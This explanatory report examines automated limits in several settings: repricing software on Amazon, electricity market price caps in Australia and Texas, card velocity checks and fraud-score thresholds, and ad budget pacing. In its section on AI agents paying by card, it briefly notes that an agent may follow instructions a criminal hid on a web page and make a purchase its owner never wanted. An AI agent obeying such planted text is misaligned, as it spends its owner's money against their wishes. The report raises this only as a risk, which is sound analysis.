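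Several sellers on Amazon often offer the same product, and Amazon gives one of them the "Buy Box", the offer that a shopper buys by default. A low price helps to win it, so many sellers use repricing software to follow their competitors' prices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes these tools as mostly sets of simple if-then rules. For example, a seller might undercut the competitor by one cent after losing the Buy Box and keep the same price after winning it. Amazon offers a free tool of this kind that usually updates prices in less than 15 minutes, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing*.

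If two sellers' programs keep undercutting each other by a cent, the price falls until one program reaches its minimum. With floors of $20 and $18, the first seller stops at $20 and the second gets the sale at $19.99. The floor is therefore part of ordinary business as well as a protection against accidents. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, found that sellers who adopted repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%.

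The program also needs a rule for what to do when the price reaches the floor. It can keep the price there, but some commercial tools reset it to a high level to encourage competitors to raise theirs. The same study found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting this strategy eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. With this strategy, the floor still protects the seller, but reaching it also triggers a price rise for buyers.

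### The $23.7 million textbook

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen explained in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the two sellers offering new copies used pricing programs that were reacting to each other.

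Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). At that rate, a $135 book would take 51 days to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93, which came on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97.

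Each rule made some sense on its own. A seller with a copy in stock would want to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin because it planned to buy one if somebody ordered it. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped.

A maximum price in either program would have ended the spiral. If profnath had set a ceiling of $200, bordeebook would have settled at $254.12. The program had to apply the ceiling after the multiplication and before sending the new price to Amazon. Comparing each new price with the other seller's price would not have worked, because the two were never more than about 27% apart. The prices of used copies were a better reference, since they were not part of the spiral.

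### Goods for a penny

A seller who sets an absurdly high price mostly loses sales, but an absurdly low price attracts buyers at once. On the evening of 12 December 2014, the repricing service RepricerExpress sent incorrect prices to Amazon's UK site for about an hour, and many goods from sellers using the service went on sale for a penny.

The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* reported that one toy seller received 1,600 orders in that hour and learned of the fault from a competitor's phone call. One customer bought 95 board games at 99p each instead of £12.99. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that the video games seller Go2Games had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59.

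Amazon cancelled most of the orders but not those it had already dispatched. This was hardest on sellers who kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses, where dispatch was automatic. The toy seller took his shop offline immediately, but Amazon had already marked more than £30,000 of his orders as dispatched. Another seller asked Amazon to stop an order for 59 mobile phones at a penny each, but its distribution centre marked the order as dispatched 24 hours later.

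Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blamed a self-reinforcing loop in the software, but the company's statements gave no cause. If there was a loop, a working minimum price should have stopped it, so either the affected products had no useful minimum or the fault bypassed it. A floor inside the failing program is a poor defence for the same reason that Knight Capital's share counter was.

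The price floor would have been more reliable in Amazon's own system, which received every price after RepricerExpress had calculated it. A £10 minimum there would have taken the £12.99 board game off sale, whatever had caused the wrong price. A cap on the quantity each customer could buy would have reduced the loss but not prevented it, because many people placed orders.

Amazon had already introduced such a check in autumn 2013. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Feature Helps Avoid Costly Pricing Errors* (2014) describes price alerts that deactivated listings with suspicious prices. Sellers could switch the alerts off, and some did because the alerts had taken listings down without warning. In the week before the penny sales, Amazon UK announced that it would remove the blanket opt-out from 14 January 2015, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*.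 After the glitch, the chief executive of RepricerExpress advised sellers to leave the alerts on.

A marketing director at the rival service Feedvisor also suggested that sellers ship orders themselves so they would have time to check prices before the goods left. This would help protect sellers, but they would lose much of the convenience of Amazon's warehouses.

### Amazon's check in 2026

Amazon now has two kinds of price check. Sellers can set a minimum and maximum price for each product. *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API*, Amazon's guide for software developers, calls these limits "guardrails" and tells developers to set both before they attach an automatic pricing rule to a product. In the version of the tool that sellers use directly, the minimum is part of the setup but the maximum is optional.

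Amazon also checks prices itself, whether or not the seller has set limits. It tells sellers that it looks for potential errors using several factors, including its fair pricing policy and the price of the current Buy Box offer. It notifies the seller of a suspected error, and in more serious cases it may deactivate the listing until the seller reviews the price. *What does this mean?*, a post by Seller_wM0nLLkM8WJfx on Amazon's forum, quotes a notice that gives three examples of an error: a price below the seller's minimum, one above the seller's maximum, and one significantly higher than recent prices on or off Amazon.

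The third example covers more than mistakes. A seller may deliberately charge more than others because its costs are higher or its stock is scarce. Amazon has an interest in low prices, and its test still flags such an unusual price as a possible error.

Sellers complain about this often. The seller who quoted the notice had lost a listing for $10 yarn that no one else was offering. In *Listings being removed/defeatured at random for absurd "high price" mistakes from Amazon*, a wheel seller complained that the "average selling prices" Amazon showed were sometimes below what the factory charged for the wheels. In *My Listing Keep Getting Inactive Again and again*, Seller_fhtWa2K4cOEUP (2026) reported that Amazon kept deactivating a listing even after attempts to lower the price, and that the support case was still unresolved after 13 days. These are individual accounts from aggrieved sellers,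 and Amazon hasn't published how often its test is wrong.

Sellers also find it hard to avoid triggering the test because the thresholds are not public. RepricerExpress' *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors*, written when the opt-out ended, reported that Amazon based its default limits on each product's price history but did not disclose them. *Potential pricing errors*, a Repricer.com help page, recommends that sellers set their own limits on Amazon to prevent further deactivations. This is good advice if the limits are realistic, but a seller tired of interruptions can enter a minimum of one penny, which would not prevent a repeat of December 2014.

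### When costs change

A seller's minimum price is usually an estimate of cost plus a margin, so it becomes outdated when the cost changes. Suppose a product costs $60 from the supplier plus $15 in fees and postage, and the seller sets a floor of $80. If the supplier's price rises to $70, the total cost becomes $85, and each sale at the floor loses $5. Repricing software is likely to lower the price to the floor quickly, because undercutting pushes prices down.

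A seller who sets price limits both in a repricer and on Amazon has to update both. Repricer.com's help page *Minimum and Maximum Prices* explains that the service prices products within its own limits and doesn't change those on Amazon, which serve as a "final safety net". If the seller raises only the repricer's limits, the program may send a price of $95 to a listing whose maximum on Amazon is still $90, and Amazon will take the listing down. Sellers can avoid this by widening the range on Amazon first, or by always keeping it wider than the repricer's, though the second option makes Amazon's limits a weaker check.

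Repricer.com can automatically calculate a product's minimum price from its cost, Amazon's fees and the seller's desired margin. The service downloads the fees, but the seller has to upload the cost whenever it changes. Any mistake in that figure affects every price calculated from it.

Postage causes further problems because Repricer.com includes it in its price limits and Amazon does not. *Troubleshooting product repricing below min or above max* gives the example of a book with a minimum of €5.99, which may sell for €3.39 plus €2.60 postage. If the program assumes a £4.49 delivery charge when delivery is free, it can list an item with a £10 floor at £5.51 without detecting a breach. A new minimum also doesn't always take effect immediately. On eBay, the service reprices on a schedule, so the old price can remain for a few hours.

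If Amazon caps the price of wheels below what the factory charges, the seller can stop selling them, and few other people will notice. The consequences are much greater when power stations face a price cap below their costs.

### Australia's $300 cap

Eastern Australia's electricity market covers five regions: Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania. Generators offer power at prices they choose. Every five minutes, software at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) accepts the cheapest offers that will meet demand, and the most expensive offer it accepts generally sets the price for everyone in the region. In June 2022 the legal ceiling on that price was A$15,100 per megawatt-hour (the amounts below are also in Australian dollars).

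The ceiling is high because occasional very high prices are meant to pay for power stations that seldom run. A second limit protects buyers when high prices last too long. AEMO adds up a region's 2,016 five-minute prices from the previous seven days. If the sum passes the cumulative price threshold, a much lower administered price cap replaces the ordinary ceiling until the sum has fallen back.

In June 2022 the threshold was $1,359,100, equivalent to an average price of $674 for the week or seven and a half hours at the ceiling. The administered cap was $300. The threshold works like a circuit breaker, but it tightens the price limit instead of stopping trade.

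Regulators had set the $300 cap in 2008, when it was far above the running cost of most power stations. A less efficient gas turbine burns about 11 gigajoules of gas to produce a megawatt-hour. With gas at $10 a gigajoule, the fuel costs $110, well below the cap. But by June 2022 the war in Ukraine had pushed up world fuel prices, and many Australian coal units were out of service. Only a separate emergency cap kept gas down to $40 a gigajoule in the main eastern markets. At that price, fuel for the same turbine cost $440 per megawatt-hour, so its owner lost $140 on each megawatt-hour sold at $300.

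Queensland passed the threshold on the evening of 12 June, and New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia followed on 13 June. Once the cap applied, generators withdrew large amounts of capacity from the market. AEMO forecast shortages and used its emergency powers to order power stations to run. By 14 June it was directing about 5,000 megawatts of generation. At 2:05 p.m. on 15 June it suspended the market in all five regions for the first time, because it could no longer run the market while keeping supply secure.

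During the suspension, AEMO told generators when to run and paid them according to a published price schedule, with compensation for those whose costs were higher. Market pricing resumed on 23 June and the suspension formally ended the next day. AEMO had avoided ordering any blackouts for lack of supply.

Broken coal units and scarce fuel would have made that week difficult even without the cap, and some owners had reason to save coal or stored water for later. But the cap removed the incentive to offer the remaining capacity. Generators could claim compensation for losses under the cap, but the claims process was slow and almost untested. Waiting for AEMO to order them to run gave them a clearer way to get paid. Withdrawing was therefore sensible for each owner, but the system became unmanageable when many did it at once.

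From 1 December 2022, the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the market's rules, doubled the administered cap to $600. It first set the change to expire in mid-2025, then extended it. In May 2024 New South Wales passed the cumulative threshold again. The $600 cap applied for about a week and the market kept running, but this was an easier test than 2022 because gas was much cheaper.

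Under the new $600 cap, the turbine in the example covers its fuel cost until gas reaches about $55 a gigajoule. The cap is still a fixed number, so a large enough rise in fuel prices would cause the same problem. Tying the cap to the price of gas could help, but Texas had a cap of that kind in 2021 and the regulator had to suspend it during an emergency.

### Texas at the ceiling

Most of Texas has its own electricity grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). In February 2021 the market's price ceiling was US$9,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average price of about $26 the year before. The ceiling was based on an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing power. As in Australia, short periods of very high prices were supposed to reward owners for keeping spare power stations available.

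Early on 15 February, a severe winter storm froze gas wells and power stations, and ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off customers, with cuts peaking at about 20,000 megawatts. ERCOT's pricing software counted only the demand that was still connected, so it underestimated the shortage, and at one point the price fell to about $1,200. The state's Public Utility Commission considered this wrong and ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the shortage. ERCOT held them at or near $9,000 until the morning of 19 February, although it had stopped ordering power cuts shortly before midnight on 17 February.

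A buyer that needed one megawatt continuously would have paid $720,000 for 80 hours at $9,000 per megawatt-hour. At the average 2020 price, the same megawatt would have cost about $228,000 for a whole year. Brazos Electric, a large supplier owned by local cooperatives, filed for bankruptcy on 1 March after ERCOT billed it about $2 billion. The market's independent monitor estimated that holding the price up after the power cuts ended added $16 billion in charges, before netting out what companies owed each other. The commission declined to change the prices, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld its orders in 2024.

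In this case the ceiling was high enough to cover generators' costs, but its designers had assumed that shortages would be brief. When the price is $9,000 for two hours, a factory can save money by shutting down, and an owner can profit by starting an idle plant. But high prices couldn't get frozen gas wells flowing again, and after the first day they probably drew little extra supply or voluntary saving.

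Texas had a second limit for long periods of high prices. Each year, ERCOT kept a running total of what a hypothetical gas plant would have earned above its fuel cost. When that total passed $315,000 per megawatt, the ceiling was supposed to fall to $2,000 or 50 times the price of gas, whichever was higher. The multiple was meant to keep the lower ceiling from falling below generators' fuel costs, as Australia's ceiling did 16 months later.

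During the storm, gas traded at several hundred dollars per million British thermal units. At any gas price above $180, the "lower" ceiling exceeded $9,000, and at $400 it would have been $20,000. The commission suspended the rule and left the ceiling at $9,000. Linking the ceiling to gas protected generators but left buyers with no useful limit, because the gas price had risen even further above normal than the electricity price.

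Later in 2021 the commission removed the multiple, leaving the lower ceiling at $2,000, and allowed generators to recover their actual costs above it. It also cut the high ceiling from $9,000 to $5,000 from 1 January 2022. Under a state law passed after the storm, an emergency ceiling takes over if prices have been at the high ceiling for 12 hours within a 24-hour period. The commission set the emergency ceiling at $2,000.

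Under these rules, the buyer in the example would pay at most $60,000 for the first 12 hours. If the emergency ceiling then lasted for the other 68 hours, the buyer would pay up to $136,000 more, for a total of at most $196,000 instead of $720,000. The lower ceilings also reduce what a rarely used power station can earn in a shortage, so Texas may need to pay for spare capacity in some other way.

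The time trigger requires no estimate of how high fuel prices might go. The law separately lets generators claim reasonable and verifiable operating costs above the emergency ceiling, so a plant that spends $2,500 on fuel can keep running without raising the market price to $2,500. Australia's rules also provided for compensation in 2022, but too few generators stayed in the market, so the Texan arrangement depends on owners trusting that they will be paid promptly.

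## Card payments: velocity checks and fraud scores

A bank that issues payment cards applies separate limits to each customer, whereas electricity regulators set one price ceiling for a whole market. The bank has a second or two to decide on each payment, without knowing for certain who is using the card. Some limits are fixed amounts, and others depend on an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent, so the bank has to accept turning away some honest customers.

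### From request to settlement

Suppose someone orders an $80 pair of shoes online. The shop can run its own checks first and, for instance, refuse a delivery address it knows from earlier frauds. It then sends an authorization request through its bank, the acquirer, to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network passes the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the buyer the card. Because the network handles payments for thousands of banks, it can add a fraud score based on far more data than one issuer has.

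The issuer normally makes the final decision. It checks that the card is valid, that enough credit is available, that the payment is within any limits the card's owner has set, and that the fraud risk is acceptable. If the issuer's systems are down, the network may approve or decline the payment on its behalf, within limits the issuer agreed to beforehand.

An approval places a hold on $80 of the buyer's credit without moving any money. The hold is the same kind of reservation that prepaid phone networks use. If the card has a limit of $1,000 and the buyer owes $600, the available credit falls from $400 to $320. When the shop ships the shoes, it submits the final amount and the issuer replaces the hold with a charge. The banks typically settle with each other within a few days. If the shop never submits a charge, the hold expires, usually after several days, though holds for hotels and car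 rentals last longer.

Each party has different evidence. An issuer can notice that one card was used at 20 shops in an hour, but if a thief uses 20 cards from 20 banks at one shop, only the shop, its acquirer or the network can link the payments.

### Counting over a sliding window

Card companies call their velocity limits "velocity checks". The software keeps a separate counter for each card, device, internet address, delivery address or merchant, and a payment may have to pass several of these checks.

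A velocity check might allow a card three payments in any ten minutes. The software stores the time of each payment and, when a new request arrives, counts those from the previous ten minutes. If the card paid at 10:00, 10:04 and 10:07, the software declines a request at 10:09 because it would be the fourth. By 10:11 the first payment is too old to count, so a new request can go through. Unlike a daily limit that restarts at midnight, this rule has no fixed reset time to exploit.

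The result changes if declined requests count too. The request declined at 10:09 then counts toward the limit, so the software also declines the one at 10:11. Counting declined requests helps against a thief who is guessing a card's security code, since most of the guesses fail, but it can also lock out an honest customer who keeps trying.

Thieves who buy stolen card numbers in bulk often test them with tiny purchases to see which still work. If a program donates $1 to a charity with each of 500 cards, it won't trigger a limit on uses per card or a cap on the amount. A limit of four different cards per device per hour stops the program at the fifth card. The thief may then fake a new device for every attempt, but the charity can still count 500 donations in an hour on a site that normally gets ten.

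These counters also produce false alarms, for example when two hundred students share one delivery address or a shop's payments jump on the first day of a sale.

### The European contactless rule

EU law sets a velocity limit on contactless payments. It normally requires "strong customer authentication", meaning the payer proves their identity in two ways, such as having the card and knowing its PIN. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip this if a contactless payment is no more than €50 and either the previous contactless payments since the last authentication total no more than €150 or the card has made no more than five in a row.

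The European Banking Authority, or EBA, has confirmed that a bank applies either the sum limit or the count limit, but not both. A thief with a stolen card could spend €250 under the count limit, in five payments of €50, and €200 under the sum limit, read literally, because the €150 covers only previous payments. For a customer who buys €3 coffees, the count limit requires a PIN after €15 of spending and the sum limit only after about €150. The sum limit is therefore slightly safer and much less of a nuisance, at least for people who make small purchases.

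The EBA explained in a separate answer that only successful payments count towards the limit, so a bank that wants to catch repeated failed attempts needs another counter.

The sum and the count have no time window and return to zero when the cardholder authenticates. A thief who waits a week between purchases would pass any ten-minute velocity check but still reach this limit.

The UK inherited the rule and raised the amounts. According to the consumer group Which?, the limit on a single payment rose from £10 in 2007 to £100 in 2021. An earlier version of the FCA's *Article 11 Contactless payments at point of sale* combined that cap with either a cumulative limit of £300 or a limit on the number of payments.

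The UK has since dropped the fixed amounts. The FCA's *Exemptions from strong customer authentication*, as amended on 19 March 2026, lets a provider skip authentication for any contactless payment it identifies as "posing a low level of risk". The FCA noted in *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) that contactless fraud cost about 1.3p per £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. But those losses occurred while the £100 limit was in force, so they are weak evidence of how much fraud to expect without it.

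Financial Institutions News (2025) reports that 84% of public responses opposed the change. The FCA replied that it didn't expect firms to alter their limits. So far it seems to have been right, because all 13 card providers that Which? contacted said they had no immediate plans to do so. Most customers have little need for a higher limit, since the average contactless payment in 2025 was just under £18, according to the trade body UK Finance.

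The new rule relies on each provider's judgement of risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that under the FCA's guidance, a significant rise in fraud could be a sign that a provider is using the exemption for payments that don't qualify. The guidance also asks providers to consider letting customers set their own limit.

### From a probability to a decision

A provider usually judges which payments are low-risk using a fraud model trained on past payments that turned out to be honest or fraudulent. The model combines details of a new payment, including the amount, place, device and velocity counters, into one score. If the score is a calibrated probability, about 2 in 100 payments scored at 2% should turn out to be fraudulent.

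The provider then chooses two thresholds. It approves payments that score below the lower one, declines those that score above the higher one, and asks the payer to authenticate for those in between. The best thresholds depend on what each kind of mistake costs.

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $100 and a lost honest sale costs $10. A challenge makes one honest customer in ten give up, and one fraudster in ten gets past it. If the probability of fraud is *p*, the expected costs in dollars are:

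- approve: 100*p*
- challenge: (1 − *p*) + 10*p*
- decline: 10(1 − *p*)

A challenge is cheaper than approval when *p* is above 1/91, or about 1.1%. Declining is cheaper than a challenge only when *p* is above 9/19, or about 47%. With these costs, the provider should rarely decline a payment outright if it can challenge the payer.

If no challenge is possible, the provider should decline the sale when *p* is above 10/110, or about 9%. An issuer that wrongly declines the same sale may lose only a $1 fee, because the shop loses the rest. If the issuer also bears the fraud losses, its own best threshold is about 1%. Competition restrains issuers somewhat, because customers can switch to a card that works. Brokers have the opposite incentive to issuers, which is to set their order limits too loosely.

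### Why most blocked payments may be honest

Suppose 0.1% of a million payments are fraudulent, and a rule catches 70% of the fraud but wrongly stops 1% of the honest payments. The rule blocks 700 of the 1,000 fraudulent payments and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones, so only about 6.5% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent.

The errors occur because only a small share of payments are fraudulent. To block no more honest payments than fraudulent ones, the rule could stop at most 0.07% of honest payments, about a fourteenth of its actual rate.

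Real fraud can be even rarer. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EBA and the European Central Bank, puts fraud in 2024 at 0.033% of the value of payments with European cards and about 0.015% of their number. At 0.015%, a million payments include 150 frauds. The same rule would catch 105 of them and block almost 10,000 honest payments, or about 95 for every fraud caught.

Reported fraud counts only successful attempts, so the share of attempted payments that are fraudulent is higher than the reported rate. Banks also don't apply the same rule to every payment. If a model gives most payments a very low score, its errors can fall mostly on a small, riskier group.

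Published evidence on false declines is weaker than evidence on fraud, because a bank often never learns whether a payment it declined was legitimate. The consultancy Javelin estimated in 2015 that false declines in the United States affected $118 billion of purchases a year, about 13 times the value of card fraud. That figure overstates the harm, since some customers would have completed the purchase with another card.

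Learned models can reduce false positives. In 2018 Roy Wedge and colleagues at MIT and the bank BBVA tested one on 1.85 million card payments that were not in its training data. They calculated more than 200 features for each payment, many of them describing how the card had been used before. The model produced 54% fewer false positives than the system a large bank was already using. The same reduction would cut the wrongly blocked payments in the first example from 9,990 to about 4,600, which is still more than six for every fraud caught.

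The test used one bank's past data, and some of the researchers had a company that sold the technique. Simple rules are still useful because a model needs examples of a new kind of fraud before it can learn to recognise it. Customers may take weeks to report those examples, whereas a bank can add a velocity rule the same afternoon.

### A limit that depends on the fraud rate

For online payments, European law controls how far a bank may rely on its own score. The regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets a bank skip strong authentication for low-risk payments up to an amount that depends on its measured fraud rate:

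| Fraud rate on remote card payments | Largest payment the bank may exempt |
|---|---:|
| 0.13% or less | €100 |
| 0.06% or less | €250 |
| 0.01% or less | €500 |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote card payments divided by the value of all remote card payments, over a rolling 90 days. It includes payments made with strong authentication and fraud where the bank recovered the money. The bank also has to score each payment and can't use the exemption if it finds, for example, abnormal spending, unusual information about the payer's device or an abnormal location.

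A bank whose customers make €1 billion of remote card payments in 90 days, including €500,000 of fraud, has a fraud rate of 0.05%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €700,000, the rate becomes 0.07% and the bank must report this to its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. It can start again after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has shown the regulator the evidence.

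This is a slow circuit breaker on the bank's discretion, because criminals could exploit a weak model for six months before the bank has to stop. The bank has a reason to act sooner because, according to the EBA's fraud report, a provider that skips authentication is liable for unauthorised payments.

The fraud report also found that within the European Economic Area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. Banks are supposed to exempt the safest payments from authentication, so authentication may reduce fraud by more than this difference suggests. For credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher with strong authentication, which the report attributes to banks authenticating the riskier transfers.

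These bands will eventually change. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. When Berryman (2026) reported this in *Two EU sites, two clocks* on 2 November, the regulation still needed a second reading in the European Parliament, followed by signature and publication.

Sources differ on when the new rules would apply. The law firm Arthur Cox, writing about the compromise text before its adoption, says most of the regulation would apply 21 months after entry into force. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, reporting on the Council's vote in *Ue*, says the rules would take effect gradually between 18 and 21 months after publication. Either way, the current bands should last until at least the middle of 2028.

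The text that the Council of the EU (2026) published in April contains no replacement bands. It leaves the exemptions to the EBA, which may base them on fraud risk, the amount and recurrence of a payment, the channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. In *PSD3 and PSR*, A&L Goodbody says that consumers and businesses may get different thresholds. The Council's text also requires the payer's provider to monitor each transaction before executing it, and makes the provider liable for the payer's loss if it doesn't.

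### Limits set by the card's owner

A fraud score estimates whether the right person is paying, but not whether an employee should be buying a $900 chair. Many company cards therefore let the employer limit how much employees spend and at which types of merchant.

An employer might restrict a company card to office-supply shops, with limits of $200 per purchase and $1,000 a month. The issuer enforces these as hard limits when it receives each authorization request.

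Limits on merchant type are imprecise because they rely on a four-digit code that the acquirer assigns to each merchant according to its main business. The code doesn't identify the items bought, so a card restricted to supermarkets can usually also be used to buy gift cards there. An online marketplace may have one code for everything it sells.

Virtual cards, which are card numbers without a plastic card, allow tighter control because a company can create one for each supplier. The card for a $50 monthly software subscription can have a monthly limit of $50, so a thief who steals the number can spend at most that much each month. But if the supplier raises its price to $55, the payment fails, and the company may lose the service before anyone notices the failed payment.

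The new EU regulation would require providers to offer ordinary customers spending limits and blocking features, according to PYMNTS. The Council's text also requires strong authentication before a customer can raise a spending limit online, which prevents a thief who has only the card details from removing the limit.

### When the final charge is higher than the authorized amount

An issuer checks a card's limits against the amount in the authorization request, but the final charge may be higher. Suppose a card with a monthly limit of $500 has $420 of spending on it, and a restaurant requests $75. The total would be $495, so the issuer approves. The customer then adds a $15 tip and the restaurant submits $90, which brings the total to $510, $10 over the limit. Network rules have traditionally allowed restaurants to charge about 20% more than the authorized amount to cover tips.

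Fuel pumps can produce a much larger gap between the hold and the final charge, because the customer authorizes the payment before anyone knows how much fuel the car will take. In the United States, a pump may request only $1 to check that the card is valid and later submit the full cost, up to a maximum that Visa and Mastercard raised to $175 in 2022. A $1 hold sets aside almost none of the money for the purchase. Some pumps request the maximum instead, which helps keep the purchase within the card's limit but can tie up $175 of a customer's money for a $40 purchase.

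The issuer can't check the limit before an offline payment. For example, a terminal on an aeroplane may accept cards without a connection and send the payments after landing. Chip cards can carry their own counters, which force the terminal to go online or refuse the sale after a certain number or total value of offline payments. These counters don't include what the owner has spent elsewhere, so they can't enforce a monthly budget.

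An issuer can leave room for such charges by counting a $75 restaurant request as $90 when it checks the monthly limit. In the example, it would then have declined the meal, even if the customer had planned to tip in cash. An owner who needs an absolute maximum could instead use a prepaid balance, or block restaurants, fuel pumps and offline payments. Even then, a merchant can sometimes submit a charge that the issuer never approved.

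### When the customer is an AI agent

A legitimate AI agent can show many of the warning signs on the European list. It may run on a rented server in another country, use software the bank has never seen on that account, and buy from four unfamiliar shops in a minute at 3 a.m. A model trained on human customers would probably give such payments a high fraud score.

Card networks have acknowledged part of this problem. Visa said its Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, was meant to help merchants distinguish customers' agents from malicious bots. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a cryptographic key, and the shop can verify the signature. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to be registered and verified, and uses special payment tokens for their purchases. Neither announcement included figures on how often banks or shops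 wrongly decline agents' payments.

A registered agent can make a purchase its owner didn't want, because it misunderstood an instruction or followed text that a criminal had hidden on a web page. Its signature will still be valid, so recognising the agent isn't enough to establish that the owner wanted the purchase. Signed mandates address this separate problem by recording what the owner has authorised.

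Identifying the agent lets a bank score a payment better, because the bank can compare it with the agent's own history instead of its owner's. Velocity checks need a similar change, such as counting purchases by owner or by agent key instead of by internet address. Thousands of customers' agents may use the same company's servers, so a counter for each address would add up all their purchases and soon block everyone.

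Banks would also have to measure false declines for agents separately. Suppose agents make 10,000 of a million payments, and a model wrongly declines 30% of theirs but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate of false declines would rise from 1% to 1.3%, which a bank could easily overlook.

A challenge is also harder to use here, because the agent can't supply its owner's fingerprint. The bank can send the request to the owner's phone, but the purchase then has to wait, perhaps until morning. If the agent keeps retrying while it waits, a bank that counts declined attempts may lock the card.

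## Online advertising: budget pacing, bid caps and overspending

An advertising campaign involves far more purchases than a payment card does, and most are tiny. A person sets a budget and describes the audience, and software buys the ads. The company that enforces the budget often also sells the ads, so it earns more when it enforces the limit loosely.

*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) uses LinkedIn's system to explain how ad auctions work. Suppose an advertiser has $1,000 to attract machine-learning engineers to its website. Whenever someone opens LinkedIn, the software finds the campaigns whose audience includes that person and enters those campaigns in an auction for the available ad slots. It ranks them by bid and by measures of ad relevance, such as the predicted chance of a click. A typical advertiser takes part in many thousands of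 auctions a day, according to *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022). *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (Lee, Jalali and Dasdan, 2013) describes similar auctions on public exchanges, where software has milliseconds to decide on each bid.

### A budget, a bid cap and a target

A budget limits what a campaign spends over a day, a week or a month. A bid cap limits what the software may offer in one auction, for example $2 for a click. Like the order-size limits in share trading, a bid cap can prevent a single excessive purchase, but it doesn't prevent many unwanted purchases that are each within the limit.

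If a bid is higher than the daily budget, a single click could also cost more than the whole day's budget. OpenAI's *Daily budgets* explains that advertisers using fixed bids for ChatGPT ads can't set a daily budget below their highest bid, which prevents this.

Many advertisers also set a target cost per result, such as $10 per sale. Platforms offer this under names like "target CPA" (cost per action) or "cost cap", but it is a goal, not a hard limit, because the software has to buy ads before it knows whether they will lead to sales. If it predicts that 5% of clicks will produce a sale, it can pay up to 50 cents a click. If only 1% do, each sale costs up to $50, and the software can't correct its bids until enough results have come in.

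### What a daily budget allows

Google treats a daily budget as an average. According to Google's *About spending limits*, most campaigns may spend up to twice that average in a day and 30.4 times it in a month (365 days divided by 12). A budget of $50 a day therefore allows $100 on one day and $1,520 in a month. Google does this to spend more on days when more people are searching and less on quiet ones. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* confirms that advertisers can't opt out or use the daily budget to set a fixed daily cap.

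Other companies have similar rules, set out in Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, Amazon's *New sponsored ads daily budgeting policy and options* (2023) and OpenAI's help page. For a daily budget of $50, the limits are:

| Seller of the ads | Most in one day | Most over a longer period |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google | $100 | $1,520 a month |
| Meta | $87.50 | $350 a week |
| Amazon | $100 | $1,500 in a 30-day month |
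| OpenAI | $100 | $350 a week |

Amazon lets advertisers reduce the maximum daily overspend from 100% of the budget to 25%. Its guidance is inconsistent, because its *Sponsored Products budget best practices* still gives 25% as the rule. Meta raised its limit from 25% to 75%, according to Jon Loomer Digital's *Increased Budget Flexibility*. An optional Meta feature also lets groups of ads in a campaign share up to 20% of their budgets with each other. With it, a group with a $10 daily budget can spend up to $21 in a day and $84 in a week.

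A Google campaign with a $50 daily budget that runs only at weekends can spend $800 in a month with eight weekend days, rather than the $400 its owner might expect. Google's software still targets the full monthly amount of $1,520, and only the daily limit of $100 keeps the total to $800.

Google's monthly total also resets on the first of each month, according to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*. A campaign that had spent almost nothing by mid-June could spend $100 a day for the last 15 days of June and the first 15 of July, or $3,000 in 30 days, without breaking either limit. Google's pacing should make this unlikely, but the limits alone don't prevent it.

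Lowering the budget may not help in an emergency. OpenAI bases each day's maximum on the highest budget that was active at any point that day. If an advertiser notices a problem at noon and cuts the budget from $100 to $25, the campaign may still spend $200 before midnight, so the advertiser needs to pause it instead.

The advertiser pays for all spending up to these limits, including any above its chosen daily budget. When Seller_5LutCq6roTIcU complained on Amazon's forum about overspending on Prime Day, an employee replied that the budget is a monthly average and that a campaign may spend up to twice that amount on any day. Google covers anything beyond its limits, so if a campaign with a $20 daily limit receives $23 worth of clicks, Google bills only $20. OpenAI likewise promises not to bill more than the seven-day limit.

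### Entering fewer auctions

A campaign that bids in every auction may exhaust its budget early in the day and miss better opportunities later. Pacing software spreads out the spending, either by entering fewer auctions or by bidding less.

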